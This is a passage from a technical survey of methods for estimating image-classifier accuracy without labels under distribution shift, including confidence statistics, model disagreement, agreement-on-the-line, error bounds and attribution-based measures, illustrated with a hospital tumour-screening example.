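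*What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SoftmaxCorr, which instead compares the predictions with an estimate of the true class frequencies. It computes C = PᵀP/n from the prediction matrix P, giving a table with one row and one column per class. Off-diagonal entries are large when the classifier often divides its probability between two classes. The reference table R has the estimated class frequencies on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. SoftmaxCorr is the cosine similarity between C and R, which equals 1 when every prediction is certain and the predicted classes occur at the estimated frequencies.

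If the reference is correctly set to 2% of screening scans showing a tumour, SoftmaxCorr is 1.00 for the perfect classifier and 0.93 for the other one. With a reference of 50%, the values are 0.72 and 0.93, so the worse classifier again scores higher. Tu and colleagues estimate the class frequencies with a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text and can classify images without training on the specific task. A hospital would need such a model to estimate what share of its own scans show a tumour.

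Tu and colleagues also tested the measure on checkpoints saved every ten epochs while four networks trained on CIFAR-10. On images from a different collection, the measure's rank correlation with accuracy was above 0.93 for all four networks. These high correlations are limited evidence that the measure can help choose a checkpoint, because accuracy rises steeply early in training, and any quantity that keeps rising can correlate well with it.

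### The 2025 comparison

Deng and colleagues compared twelve statistics in 2025, first for following one model across datasets and then for ranking models on one dataset. Besides the methods already described, they included these:

- Negative entropy, averaged over the individual predictions.
- Average energy, MaNo's score and confidence optimal transport. The first two are explained below.
- Class entropy, which is the entropy of the average predicted probabilities.
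- Class transport distance, which measures how far the predicted-class frequencies are from equal.
- Information maximisation, which is class entropy minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the nine-image example it is 1.10 for the certain 3/3/3 split, and zero both when all nine images go to one class and when every class gets a probability of 1/3.

For the first task, they used three networks trained on CIFAR-10, three trained to recognise 200 bird species and five ImageNet classifiers, two of them vision-language models. The CIFAR-10, bird and first ImageNet tests each used 95 corrupted datasets. A second ImageNet test used 30 datasets with corruptions that depend on scene depth, such as fog that thickens with distance. The table gives R² averaged over the networks, recalculated from the individual results because some of the averages printed in the paper don't match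 them.

| Statistic | CIFAR-10 | Birds | ImageNet, ordinary corruptions | ImageNet, 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Negative entropy | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Average energy | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| MaNo | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
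| Class entropy | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Class transport distance | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Information maximisation | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The nuclear norm was the most consistent, but a single network can account for much of its lead. On ordinary ImageNet corruptions, average thresholded confidence had an R² of only 0.41 for ConvNeXt, compared with 0.97 for the nuclear norm. Without ConvNeXt, the average R² would be 0.97 for average thresholded confidence and 0.98 for the nuclear norm. On the 3D corruptions, average thresholded confidence did slightly better than the nuclear norm for all five models.

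The candidates for ranking were 180 ImageNet networks and 90 vision-language models, tested on six datasets, and 65 CIFAR-10 networks, tested on four. The three other datasets were Camelyon17 (45 candidates), DomainNet (pictures in different styles) and iWildCam (animal photographs from automatic cameras). For these three, the true order is by F1 score averaged over classes instead of accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation between each statistic and true performance, with the sign reversed for statistics that should fall as performance rises.

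| Statistic | ImageNet, average | CIFAR-10, average | Camelyon17 | DomainNet | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Negative entropy | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Average energy | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
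| MaNo | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Class entropy | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.63 | −0.42 |
| Class transport distance | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Information maximisation | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.83 | −0.19 |

The nuclear norm was the best statistic on only two of the thirteen datasets, Camelyon17 and DomainNet, and average thresholded confidence beat it on seven. Its advantage is that its rank correlation was at least 0.73 on every dataset, while every other statistic fell below 0.70 on at least one. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, for example, average thresholded confidence had a rank correlation of 0.22 and the nuclear norm 0.94.

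On the tumour task, the statistics based only on confidence were nearly useless for ranking models, and every statistic that included class spread did better. On iWildCam, where some animals are much more common than others, class entropy and information maximisation tended to rank worse models higher.

### MaNo

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, start from the idea that a logit reflects how far an image's features are from a class boundary. They expect correct predictions to lie further from the boundaries. Their score, MaNo, turns the logits of each image into numbers q that sum to one and then combines them over all N images and K classes:

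MaNo = ((1/NK) Σ_i Σ_k q_ik⁴)^(1/4)

Raising q to the fourth power gives most of the weight to confident predictions. If the network's outputs are confident enough on average over the dataset, q is the usual softmax probability. Otherwise, MaNo replaces exp(z) in the softmax with 1 + z + z²/2, which grows more slowly and so magnifies errors in the logits less. For the logits 6, 3 and 0, this lowers the largest q from 0.95 to 0.72.

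The replacement can also change the order of the classes, because 1 + z + z²/2 increases as a logit falls further below −1. For example, logits of 2 and −4 both give 5. The switch between the formulas is another weakness, because it relies on high confidence as a sign that the softmax is trustworthy, and overfitting also raises confidence. Two candidate models can also fall on opposite sides of the switch, so their scores come from different formulas.

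Xie and colleagues prove that MaNo depends only on the average uncertainty of the individual predictions, measured by a quantity related to entropy. MaNo therefore can't detect a collapse into one class. For nine fully confident predictions over three classes, MaNo is 0.76 whether the predictions are split evenly or all fall in one class.

In their tests with three convolutional networks, MaNo did particularly well on changes of style. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, its average R² was 0.89, compared with 0.61 for the nuclear norm. Much of this advantage came from the new normalisation. For a ResNet-18, it raised MaNo's R² on PACS from 0.54 to 0.83, and applying it to the nuclear norm raised that method's R² from 0.61 to 0.85. MaNo gives only a score, so converting it to an accuracy estimate requires fitting a line to labelled datasets.

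### Meta-distribution energy

The energy of an image is −log Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_j is the logit for class j. It is low when at least one logit is high. The logits 6, 3 and 0 give an energy of −6.05, while 2, 1 and 0 give −2.41. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024) observed in *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation* that correctly classified images tend to have lower energy, and that the average energy rises as corruption gets worse and accuracy falls.

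Average energy is a poor way to compare networks, because adding 10 to every logit lowers every energy by 10 without changing any prediction. Different networks can have logits in very different ranges, which may help explain why average energy has weak results in the ranking table.

Peng and colleagues instead propose meta-distribution energy. It applies a softmax across the energies of all N images, takes the negative logarithm of each result and averages them. If Z_i is the energy of image i, this simplifies to

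MDE = log Σ_i exp(Z_i) − (1/N) Σ_i Z_i

The measure now responds to differences in energy between images, but it misses a change that shifts every energy by the same amount. For four images, it is log 4 = 1.39 whether all the energies are −8 or all are −2, but 4.51 if three are −8 and one is −2. It also grows with the number of images, even when the mix of energies stays the same.

Peng and colleagues estimated accuracy by fitting a line between meta-distribution energy and accuracy on labelled synthetic datasets. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average error on four collections of new photographs was 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the nuclear norm. On a smaller version of ImageNet, the errors were 2.2 and 3.8 points. The relation was much weaker in tests by Xie and colleagues, with an average R² of 0.05 on PACS and 0.42 on DomainNet.

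### The gradient norm

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, measure the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, computed on the target images. They expect the gradient to be larger when the network fits the images badly.

Calculating a gradient requires labels, so the method assigns one to each image. The label is the predicted class if the confidence is above 0.5, and a class chosen at random otherwise. The method then computes the cross-entropy on all the target images and its gradient for the last layer's weights, without updating the weights. The score is a norm of this gradient, (Σ |g|^0.3)^(1/0.3), where the sum runs over the gradient's entries g.

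For an image with features h, the gradient for the weights of class k is (p_k − y_k)h, where p_k is the predicted probability and y_k is 1 for the assigned label and 0 for the other classes. If the assigned label is the predicted class and the confidence is 0.99, the factor p_k − y_k for that class is only −0.01. If the label is a random class with a probability of 0.10, the factor is −0.90. The score therefore mostly measures low confidence, and confident errors hardly affect it. The tumour classifier that labels every scan "normal" with confidence 0.99 would have a gradient close to zero, so the method would estimate that its accuracy is high. With two classes, the confidence is never below 0.5, so the method almost never assigns random labels.

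Xie and colleagues tested the score on eleven benchmarks, following each of three networks across datasets. On Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in several styles, the score's average R² was 0.84, compared with 0.77 for average confidence and 0.48 for average thresholded confidence. In the MaNo experiments, which used the same networks and training settings, the nuclear norm reached 0.73 on Office-Home. The nuclear norm did better than the score on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (0.995 compared with 0.97) and on Living-17 (0.96 compared with 0.93).

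The result can depend heavily on the threshold. For a ResNet-18 on Office-31, R² was 0.67 with a threshold of 0.5 but 0.11 with 0.8. Like the nuclear norm, the gradient norm must be converted to an accuracy with a fitted line. It also needs a correction when comparing networks of different sizes, because doubling the number of last-layer weights while their gradients stay the same size makes the norm about ten times larger.

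## Using disagreement between models

The statistics in the previous section all come from one network's outputs, where a confident error looks the same as a confident correct prediction. A second network trained for the same task can expose some of these errors, because when two networks give an image different labels, at least one of them is wrong.

### Training the same network twice

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues use this fact to estimate the error rate. They train a network twice on the same labelled images, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the images. They then run both copies on unlabelled images and count how often the predicted classes differ. If the copies differ on 90 of 1,000 scans, the estimated error rate is 9% and the estimated accuracy is 91%. The method uses only the predicted classes, so inflated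 confidence doesn't affect the estimate.

When Jiang and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-18 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with different starting weights, the average test error was 33.7% and the average disagreement between copies was 30.7%. When the copies also had different training images, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%. It isn't obvious why the two rates should be close, because two copies that are each wrong on 10% of the images could disagree on none of the images (if they make identical mistakes) or on 20% (if they share no mistakes).

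To apply the method, a hospital that receives a finished classifier needs either a second, separately trained copy from the developer or the training images and the means to train one itself.

### Why calibration makes disagreement equal error

Suppose a developer trains a very large number of copies, and 70% of them label a certain scan "tumour" and 30% "normal". The ensemble's probabilities for this scan are then 0.7 and 0.3. Two copies picked at random disagree if one says "tumour" and the other "normal", which has a probability of

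0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

Now suppose the ensemble is calibrated, so that 70% of the scans with this split of votes do show a tumour. A random copy is wrong with probability 0.3 when the scan shows a tumour and 0.7 when it is normal, so the expected error of a single copy is also 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The majority vote would be wrong on only 30% of these scans.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, the expected disagreement between two copies equals their expected error on a dataset if the ensemble is calibrated on it. The individual networks may be overconfident, as long as the votes of many copies are calibrated. If the ensemble isn't calibrated, the two quantities can differ. For example, if only 40% of the scans with a 70/30 vote showed a tumour, the expected error would be 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54, but the disagreement would still be 0.42.

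Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this argument is circular. Checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on the target images requires labeling some of them, and those labels could be used to measure the accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge this problem. Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement is the error rate implied by the ensemble's own probabilities, so the theorem follows almost immediately from the definition of calibration.

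One experiment tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the CIFAR-10 test images and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The ensemble's calibration got worse as the experiment included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10, so calibration is less reliable in the cases where a hospital would most need it.

In the same tests, the error rose almost linearly with disagreement even as calibration got worse, a relation the theorem doesn't explain. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting performance under distribution shift, found rank correlations between agreement and accuracy of 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1. Calibration failed on both datasets and was much worse on RxRx1. These correlations support using agreement to rank accuracies, but not treating agreement as equal to accuracy.

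### Shared mistakes

Disagreement is too low when the copies make the same mistakes. For two classes, a lemma in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the exact relation, which can be rearranged as

disagreement = 2 × (average error rate − share of images that both get wrong)

Suppose each copy misclassifies 200 of 1,000 scans, so that its accuracy is 80%:

| Scans that both get wrong | Disagreement | Estimated accuracy |
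|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 20% | 80% |
| 180 | 4% | 96% |
| 200 | 0% | 100% |

The estimate is right only if the copies share exactly half of their errors. Copies trained on the same images often learn the same shortcuts, so a new stain that causes errors in one is likely to cause errors in the other.

Jiang and colleagues measured how far this can go on PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained pairs of ResNet-50 networks on one style and tested them on the others. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights, pretrained on ImageNet, except in the last layer. These are some of the results, averaged over five pairs:

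| Training images | Test images | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Paintings | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Paintings | Sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

For networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, disagreement implies an accuracy of 79%, but the true accuracy is 33%. Disagreement also ranks the cases incorrectly, since the two with the most errors have the least disagreement. Shared pretraining isn't the only cause of these failures, because networks trained on cartoons from random starting weights had an error of 69.1% on paintings but a disagreement of only 41.9%.

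### Self-training ensembles

In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) train several check models, aiming to make them disagree with the classifier wherever it is wrong. They mark every target image on which the majority of the check models differ from the classifier. They then add these images to the training data with the majority's label and a small weight, and train the check models again. After five rounds, they estimate the classifier's accuracy as the share of target images left unmarked.

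The method works if the check models meet three conditions. They must be right where the classifier is right, keep disagreeing with it on images already marked, and be either correct or divided among themselves on its remaining errors. If they repeat the classifier's mistakes, the method overestimates accuracy, as simple disagreement does.

Chen and colleagues tested two ways of building the check models. One starts each from different random weights. The other, called representation matching, trains the network so that the features of source and target images have similar distributions, and uses its successive checkpoints as the check models. The average errors of the estimates, in percentage points, were as follows:

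| Target images | Average confidence | Random starts | Representation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in different styles | 40.4 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office-31 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 35.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| iWildCam | 38.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Representation matching did better except on iWildCam, where the class frequencies differ between source and target. When they differ, matching the two distributions can align animals of one species with those of another. A hospital would therefore need to know something about the shift to choose between the two versions. It would also need the source training images.

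### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses agreement between models to learn how accuracy changes between source and target, rather than treating agreement as an accuracy. It builds on earlier work showing that, for many shifts, the source and target accuracies of different models lie close to a straight line, but fitting that line requires target labels. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows almost the same line, and agreement can be measured without target labels.

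The simpler version of their method, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled source images held out from training.
2. For every pair of models, measure how often they agree on the source images and on the target images.
3. Transform all these percentages with the inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹, which makes the relation straighter, and fit a line that predicts target agreement from source agreement.
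4. Apply the line to each model's transformed source accuracy and transform the result back.

Suppose the line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2, and a model has a source accuracy of 90%. Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28, and the line gives 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.2 = 0.824. Φ(0.824) is about 0.80, so the estimated target accuracy is about 80%.

ALine-S uses a model's own target predictions only through the fitted line. A second version, ALine-D, uses them directly. Let s_i and t_i be the transformed source and target accuracies of model i, let v_ij and u_ij be the transformed source and target agreements of models i and j, and let a be the slope. If both lines are the same, then

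(t_i + t_j)/2 = u_ij + a × [(s_i + s_j)/2 − v_ij]

Every term on the right-hand side is known. Each pair of models gives one such equation, so three models are enough to solve for their three target accuracies. With more models, there are more equations than unknowns, and the method finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations.

Baek and colleagues used 50 networks for ImageNetV2 and at least 150 for each of the other datasets below. The table gives R² for the agreement line and the average error of three estimates, in percentage points. "Agreement" means using the agreement between models directly as the accuracy estimate.

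| Target images | R² of agreement line | Agreement | Average thresholded confidence | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 5.98 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 5.42 | 4.35 | 3.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 6.70 | 1.14 | 2.06 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 8.99 | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 6.79 | 11.93 | 5.47 |
| iWildCam | 0.424 | 7.35 | 12.12 | 4.95 |

On RxRx1, where *ODP-Bench* found the rank correlation of 0.979, using agreement as the estimate of accuracy gave an error of 8.7 points, while ALine-D's error was 0.3 points.

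A hospital with only one model can use checkpoints from its training run as the collection. With checkpoints of a single ResNet-18, ALine-D was off by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1, and with those of a single ResNet-50, it was off by 3.6 points on ImageNetV2. The collection has to consist of neural networks, because for other types of model, such as random forests and linear models, the agreement line had a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line.

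The linear relationship fails on Camelyon17, the tumour task, where models with the same source accuracy can have very different accuracies at a new hospital. It also fails on iWildCam, where average confidence was slightly more accurate than ALine-D, with an error of 4.46 points. The agreement points were also scattered on both datasets, so a user could have seen the warning without labels. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that the linear relationship between accuracies also fails on SearchQA, a question-answering dataset.

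An estimate can be poor even when the agreement points lie on a line. On CIFAR-10.2, the points fitted a line almost perfectly, but its slope was 0.84, while the accuracy line's slope was 0.77, a statistically significant difference. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a test that regroups images by how blue they are, to change the balance between rare and dominant features. Theory predicts that this makes agreement and accuracy diverge.

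### An upper limit on the error

The estimates described so far can be too high or too low. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) instead calculate a limit that the target error should not exceed. They train a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the original classifier on source images and disagree with it on target images. The critic is a linear classifier that takes the original network's features or logits as input.

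The disagreement discrepancy is the share of target images on which the two classifiers disagree, minus the same share for source images. Replacing the critic with the true labels turns disagreement into error, so the target error is exactly the source error plus the classifier's discrepancy with the true labels. The true labels are unknown, but nobody chose them to make the classifier fail, whereas the critic's training has that very aim. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that the discrepancy with the critic is at least as large as the discrepancy with the true labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

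target error ≤ source error + discrepancy with the critic + √[(n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)]

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target images held out for the calculation. The square root allows for sampling error.

Suppose the source error is 8%, and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 3% of source images and 25% of target images, a discrepancy of 22 points. With 5,000 images of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term is 4.8 points. The target error is then at most 34.8%, so the accuracy is at least 65.2%. With only 68 target images, the size of the smallest test sets in their experiments, the last term would be 18.9 points.

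The assumption is strong. Apart from sampling error, it is equivalent to the bound itself, so verifying it requires target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg justify it with evidence that simple classifiers on a network's features can be accurate even after large shifts. If no simple rule that fits the source labels disagrees much with the classifier on the target data, they consider an accurate classifier more likely than a very complicated true rule.

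The assumption probably fails for networks trained to make source and target features hard to tell apart, because the critic then has few differences to use and finds too small a discrepancy. When the critic was trained on logits, the bound held for only 75% of these networks, compared with 98.9% of the others.

### Making the bound tighter

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) points out that some target images may look just like source images. The critic is trained to agree with the classifier on source images and disagree with it on target images, so these goals conflict when the images are nearly identical. The critic can then disagree more than necessary on both sets, which makes the bound too pessimistic.

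Their method first trains another classifier to tell source from target images. When training the critic, it multiplies each target image's disagreement loss by the estimated probability that the image comes from the target. A scan with a probability of 0.95 keeps nearly its full weight, while one with a probability of 0.20 has little influence. Agreeing with the original classifier therefore adds little to the critic's loss where source and target overlap.

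This also requires assuming that the classifier's error in the overlapping region is no higher on target images than on source images. Mishra and Liu state that both bounds also require a single labelling rule that is correct for source and target. Otherwise, each bound needs an extra term that nobody can calculate without target labels.

They compared the methods on ten image benchmarks and one benchmark of online comments. The table leaves out networks trained to make source and target features alike. Coverage is the share of cases in which the method did not overestimate accuracy. The last column gives the average distance between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Both bounds used δ = 0.01.

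| Method | Coverage | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 9.9% | 10.9 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 28.6% | 6.6 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 25.3% | 7.0 |
| Disagreement discrepancy, features | 100% | 28.4 |
| Disagreement discrepancy, logits | 98.9% | 15.3 |
| ODD, features | 98.9% | 25.4 |
| ODD, logits | 93.4% | 11.9 |

The first three methods estimate the accuracy itself, so even a good one would overestimate it about half the time, but these overestimated it in at least 71% of cases. ODD with logits brought the bound 3.4 points closer to the true accuracy on average, but it failed in 6.6% of cases, more than the 1% that δ = 0.01 should allow if the assumptions hold. Mishra and Liu suspect that the method sometimes overestimates the overlap, which makes the critic agree too much. When ODD failed and the original bound held, ODD overestimated accuracy by an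 average of 2.5 points.

### Choosing a model by majority vote

A hospital that has several candidate models but no labels can use the candidates' majority vote as a substitute for the correct answer. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes EnsV as a method that combines all the candidates into an ensemble and selects the candidate whose predictions match the ensemble's most often. EnsV needs no source data.

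In *LaF*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) refine the vote by estimating each model's ability and each image's difficulty. Their method discards images on which all models agree, since these can't affect the ranking, and takes the majority label for each remaining image. A model's initial ability β is the share of the remaining images on which it matches the majority label, and an image's initial difficulty α is the share of models that differ from it.

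The method then uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first estimates how probable each label is, given the current abilities and difficulties. The second adjusts both sets of values to make the observed predictions more probable. The probability that a model is right on an image is 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)). This formula makes sense only if a larger α means an easier image, but the initial values give harder images a larger α. When the estimates stop changing, LaF ranks the models by ability, β.

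Hu and colleagues tested LaF on 165 networks for images, text and computer code. On iWildCam, the rank correlation between LaF's ranking and true accuracy was 0.39 for source images and 0.91 for images from new cameras. They attribute the difference to the spread in the models' accuracies, which were within 1.5 points of one another on the source images but spanned 11.5 points on the new ones. On source data, LaF ranked the best model first for only three of seven datasets. For a collection of Java programs, its top choice was wrong even though the rank correlation was 0.96.

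Majority methods fail when most candidates share a mistake. Suppose five models classify 1,000 scans as "tumour" or "normal". Models A, B and C all misclassify the same 200 scans because they rely on the same shortcut. Each of the five also makes a few errors that no other model makes:

| Model | Shared errors | Own errors | True accuracy | Match with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20 | 78% | 98% |
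| B | 200 | 30 | 77% | 97% |
| C | 200 | 40 | 76% | 96% |
| D | 0 | 50 | 95% | 75% |
| E | 0 | 60 | 94% | 74% |

The majority vote is wrong on the 200 scans and right on all the others. Ranking the models by how often they match the majority vote puts the two best models last and A first. Selecting A gives a regret of 17 points.

LaF's weighting makes this worse. The initial abilities, calculated on the 400 scans where the models disagree, are 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90 for A, B and C, but only 0.38 and 0.35 for D and E. On the 200 scans, the wrong label therefore has a total weight of 2.78 and the correct one 0.73, a larger margin than the original three-to-two vote.

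Near-copies among the candidates can easily cause this problem. If A, B and C are checkpoints from one training run, that run supplies three of the five votes. Keeping only A would make the vote on the 200 scans two to one for the correct label, and D would rank first.

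## Measures computed from explanations of predictions

In the example of the five models, A, B and C misclassified the same 200 scans because they relied on the same shortcut. An explanation of the predictions might show which models were right, which the predicted classes could not. If the shortcut were a pen mark at the edge of the slide, a map of the regions that raised the "tumour" score would highlight the mark for A, B and C, and the tissue for D and E.

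An attribution map scores how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. Measures built on explanations share the hypothesis that a classifier that generalises relies on relevant evidence, and does so consistently across images of the same class and across training runs. An overfitted network relies partly on details of individual training images, so the evidence behind its predictions should vary more on new images.

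To be useful for estimating accuracy, a measure computed from explanations has to work without target labels. It should also track accuracy better than average confidence does, because explanations come from the same network as the confidence scores and take more computation.

### Input gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest attribution map is the input gradient. For class c and pixel k, it is ∂z_c/∂x_k, the rate at which the logit z_c changes as the pixel gets brighter. Plotting the absolute value for every pixel gives a saliency map.

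Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer consists of channels. Each channel k is a coarse grid of numbers, A^k, that record how strongly one learned feature is present at each position. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight, which is the average gradient over its Z positions:

w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂z_c/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the weighted channels at each position and replaces negative totals with zero:

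map_ij = max(0, Σ_k w_k A^k_ij)

Suppose the layer has two channels on a two-by-two grid. The first channel is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 2 at both bottom positions and 0 elsewhere. If the weights for "tumour" are 0.5 and −0.25, the map is 2 at the top left. The total at each bottom position is −0.5, so the map is 0 there.

Several variants differ only in how they use the gradients. LayerCAM keeps a separate gradient for each position, and Grad-CAM++ computes its weights from higher-order gradients.

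### Whether the evidence is relevant

One way to judge a classifier is to compare its explanation maps with regions that an expert has outlined. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes measuring the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that the map and the outline share divided by the area that either covers. A low IoU indicates that the network relies on the background or on accompanying objects. This works only if the map marks the places that the network used, which Grad-CAM does not guarantee. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, so it ignores a channel whose gradient is 1 on the left half of the grid and −1 on the right, even though that channel may have changed the logit.

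*Anatomy of a failure* (2026) uses a less demanding test for patches of tumour tissue. Its concordance score measures how often the highest values of a Grad-CAM++ map touch the tumour as the cut-off varies from the 90th to the 100th percentile. If they touch it for cut-offs up to the 95th percentile but not above, the patch contributes 0.5. Any contact counts, because even a small piece of tumour makes the label "tumour" correct.

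Both measures require labels. An outline of a tumour contains the label and takes longer to produce than the label alone. A developer could apply these measures to outlined source images, but the result would not show which evidence the network uses at a new hospital.

Whether a prediction seems to rest on the wrong part of the image can also depend on the mapping method. In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) trained classifiers on colonoscopy images and set aside 1,000 images with outlined lesions. Predictions for 172 of these were confident, with a temperature-scaled score of at least 0.90. The highest point of the map was outside the lesion in 7 of the 172 images (4.1%) with one mapping method and in 107 (62.2%) with another.

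Even when training moves a network's evidence into the right region of the image, that move may not explain an improvement in accuracy. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) trained networks to ignore features outside regions that experts had marked. This improved accuracy under a covariate shift, but the improvement did not correspond closely to how far the attribution maps moved towards the marked regions. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be tied to a particular place in the image. For example, a network that misreads the texture of a tumour can still have a map centred on the tumour.

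People also inspect maps by eye to decide which model to trust. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether this helps them choose between image classifiers. Participants' choices did not improve significantly with Grad-CAM maps, smoothed input gradients, or even an artificial map that the researchers had designed to point clearly to the answer.

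### The size of the input gradient

An older measure discards the map and keeps only the overall size of the gradients. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, take the gradient of every class probability p_i with respect to every pixel x_j and combine them into one number, the input Jacobian norm:

‖J‖ = √(Σ_ij (∂p_i/∂x_j)²)

The norm measures how much the probabilities change when the image changes slightly. Adding random noise with a small variance ε to each pixel changes the probabilities by an expected squared distance of ε‖J‖². If the norm is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the typical change is about 0.02. The measure is the average norm over the test images, which can be computed without labels.

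Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying the width, depth, training method and other settings. For the main comparison, they kept only networks that classified all training images correctly, or at least 99.9% of them for CIFAR-100. On all four datasets, networks with a larger norm tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Because training accuracy was essentially 100%, this gap was essentially the test error, so the experiment tested the measure against accuracy.

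They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single respect, such as whether the training labels were real or random. Again, the network with the smaller accuracy gap had the smaller norm. A second measure counts how many units switch on or off as the image moves sideways. It was less useful because the count depended strongly on how many units a network had, so it could not rank networks of different sizes.

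These results are the most direct support for an explanation-based measure on networks that had fully fitted their training data. But the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, and the study did not use average confidence as a baseline. That baseline matters because the norm partly measures confidence. With two classes, the gradient of the tumour probability p is

∂p/∂x_j = p(1 − p) ∂d/∂x_j

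where d is the difference between the two logits. If the gradient of d has length 1, the gradient of p has length 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. A confident prediction therefore has a small norm whether it is right or wrong.

Novak and colleagues derived a similar relation for more classes and found the same problem in their tests. Most images with the highest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

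Growing logits can also change the norm without changing any prediction. If training triples all the logits, the length of the gradient of p falls from 0.105 to 0.007 for an image with d = 2, but rises from 0.25 to 0.69 for an image close to the boundary, with d = 0.2. The average can therefore move either way, depending on how many images are near the boundary, while accuracy stays the same.

The norm also depends on how similar the images are to the training images. For networks trained on MNIST, it dropped sharply near training images and stayed high along random paths through the space of possible images. A higher norm at a new hospital could therefore mean that its scans differ from the training scans, that the classifier makes more errors, or both.

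### Consistency across retrained networks

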